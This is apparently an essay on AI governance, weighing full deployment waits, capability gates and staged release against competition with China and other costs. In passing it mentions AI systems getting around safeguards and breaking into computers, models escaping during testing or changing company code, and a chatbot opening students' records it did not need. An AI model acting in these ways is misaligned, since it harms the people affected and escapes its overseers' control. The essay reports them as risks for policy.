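AI could help overseers too, by reading company records or running thousands of tests, an advantage bank supervisors in the 1970s did not have. But an overseer must know its AI tools are reliable before trusting them to judge other AI, and Lifland describes as nebulous the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

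AI is already in use, but governments can still build oversight before much more capable AI is deployed. Regulators can practise on today's models, much as Poland's securities commission practised on nine listed companies. That practice would be less useful if the next models are very different, so even competent staff would have to keep learning after a delay in deployment ended.

### Can governments enforce a wait?

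Post-communist governments could delay privatisation by doing nothing, but a government that wants to delay AI deployment has to stop private companies from releasing their models. It can do this at home, at least for hosted models. According to Axios, the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

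A large country can also pressure foreign developers by making them pass its tests before they sell there. Paech recommends such conditions for companies that a government can't otherwise reach. But these conditions do little to stop people from downloading weights released abroad or a foreign developer from using a dangerous model internally.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that any attempt to limit the spread of AI will keep failing. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck. Researchers everywhere know the main techniques, and the best publicly available models are only months behind the frontier. A government trying seriously to stop the spread would need to license new models and restrict open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that these powers would grow with each new technology.

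Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later officials removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example is a fair warning about banning useful tools, but it is less relevant to a short review of a few models. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

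The Trump administration's main objection is competition with China. It has publicly resisted anything like an FDA for AI because it does not want to hold back American companies. If only one country waits, its rivals gain the economic and military advantages, and people everywhere may end up using AI that the waiting country did not supervise. According to Axios, officials admit privately that they cannot leave AI entirely alone.

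The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* estimates the lead at seven months. If the United States stopped development for three years while Chinese companies kept their current pace, those companies would reach today's American frontier after seven months and could use the other 29 to move ahead. A 30-day review would use only about a seventh of the lead, and less if developers kept working on the next model during the review.

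Delaying deployment also reduces the American lead less than stopping development does, because American companies would still have the new model. But they would lose revenue that pays for further research, and a long delay could still let rivals catch up.

Lifland accepts that a long slowdown would need China's cooperation. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on the choices of developers and governments. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

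There was little sign of an agreement in 2026. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the United States opposed multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial advantage. China called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway tried to unite other countries behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 signatories include leaders from Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories warn that AI could develop faster than people's ability to manage it, and cite AI systems that got around safeguards and broke into real computers. They want mandatory testing before deployment, independent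 evaluators with enough access, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider an international institution that would bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

Neither the United States nor China was among those signatories. The call also lists the testing requirement among companies' tasks and doesn't specify which authority would enforce it. The countries that signed could still make testing a condition of selling AI to their own citizens, which would give them some influence over American and Chinese developers.

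August does not expect a pause, because no company or country can risk stopping first. She proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline and let independent auditors examine their test environments. Any country could adopt these rules without slowing its companies much, so adopting them depends far less on what rivals do than a pause would.

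August developed her view while auditing a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records it didn't need. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one.

### Is the wait worth its cost?

A long wait for AI could do much more harm than a long wait for looser bank rules. Relaxing one rule on bank lending raised output by about 0.7% after three years, and the gain later disappeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei nonetheless wants to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing its dangers can keep up.

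He has since proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI's ability to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months, though the estimate is very uncertain. The delay is therefore a modest drawback, but it also gains little time, since Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

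Kapoor and Narayanan would ask for stronger justification when a restriction targets harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Waiting for oversight does the first two, because it delays every customer to stop a few criminals or prevent a possible accident. A government could avoid the third by passing a law instead of using emergency powers, as it did in June.

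They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, which would help whether or not an attack came from AI. But they admit that the American government is bad at this work, which requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies. A government too weak to build a good regulator may also be too weak to make society resilient. A short delay and better defences can support each other, since defenders need time to fix the flaws that a new model finds.

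The trade-off may be different for countries that mainly buy AI from abroad. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* argues that African governments should build digital records, data rules and local infrastructure before they adopt AI widely. At one hospital in Gabon, nurses still keep patient records on paper and sometimes lose them. Only 38% of Africans use the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide.

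The case for putting oversight first is based mainly on the dangers of unemployment and dependence on foreign companies. Nearly 12 million Africans start looking for work each year, but employers create only about 3 million formal jobs. AI could replace workers in call centres and back offices before other jobs appear. Supporters of faster adoption reply that AI could already improve farming, medical diagnosis and teaching.

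A government can control what its hospitals and ministries buy, so this kind of wait is easier to enforce than one that covers every developer. A hospital also loses less by waiting if it has no digital records for an AI system to read. But the wait wouldn't stop a developer elsewhere from releasing a dangerous model, and many citizens could still use foreign AI on their phones.

### Full waits, capability gates and staged release

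A government that wants some oversight before deployment has three main options. It can hold back all new AI systems until an oversight institution is ready, require a test only when a model reaches a certain capability, or allow use by a small group and expand it gradually.

| | Full wait | Capability gate | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious from new systems in general | Serious from the most capable models | Visible early and limited by the number of users |
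| Late oversight | Slow enough to justify a long delay | Too late for the worst dangers | Too late once a system is in wide use |
| Competent overseer | Ready before anything new is deployed | Able to measure dangerous capabilities | Able to watch early users and stop expansion |
| Enforcement | Against every developer, perhaps for years | Against the few developers near the threshold | Against developers of hosted models |
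| Cost of waiting | Benefits of all new systems | Benefits of a few models for weeks or months | Slower access for most users |

The case for a full wait requires the strongest assumptions. If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true in the form required, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. But the premises are linked, because a government that is slow to regulate after deployment will probably also be slow to build a regulator before it. That makes late oversight look worse, but it also makes the wait longer and increases what is lost by waiting.

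A capability gate needs less justification, because it does not affect most AI and matters only if models become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues favour requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could therefore support the same law. However, a dangerous model will pass the gate if the tests miss its dangerous ability, and a gate that applies only at public release is too late if the model has already escaped during testing or changed company code. Amodei's proposed waiting period and August's audits of test environments would both start before release.

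Staged release needs the least agreement about distant dangers. Regulators watch how a few organisations use a model and widen access if it causes no serious trouble, so they can learn from real use before hundreds of millions of people depend on it. Like any small trial, staged release suits a tutoring tool better than a model that could help a single user build a weapon. It doesn't work for open weights, because any early user could copy and publish them. A developer would have to pass a capability gate before sharing them with anyone.
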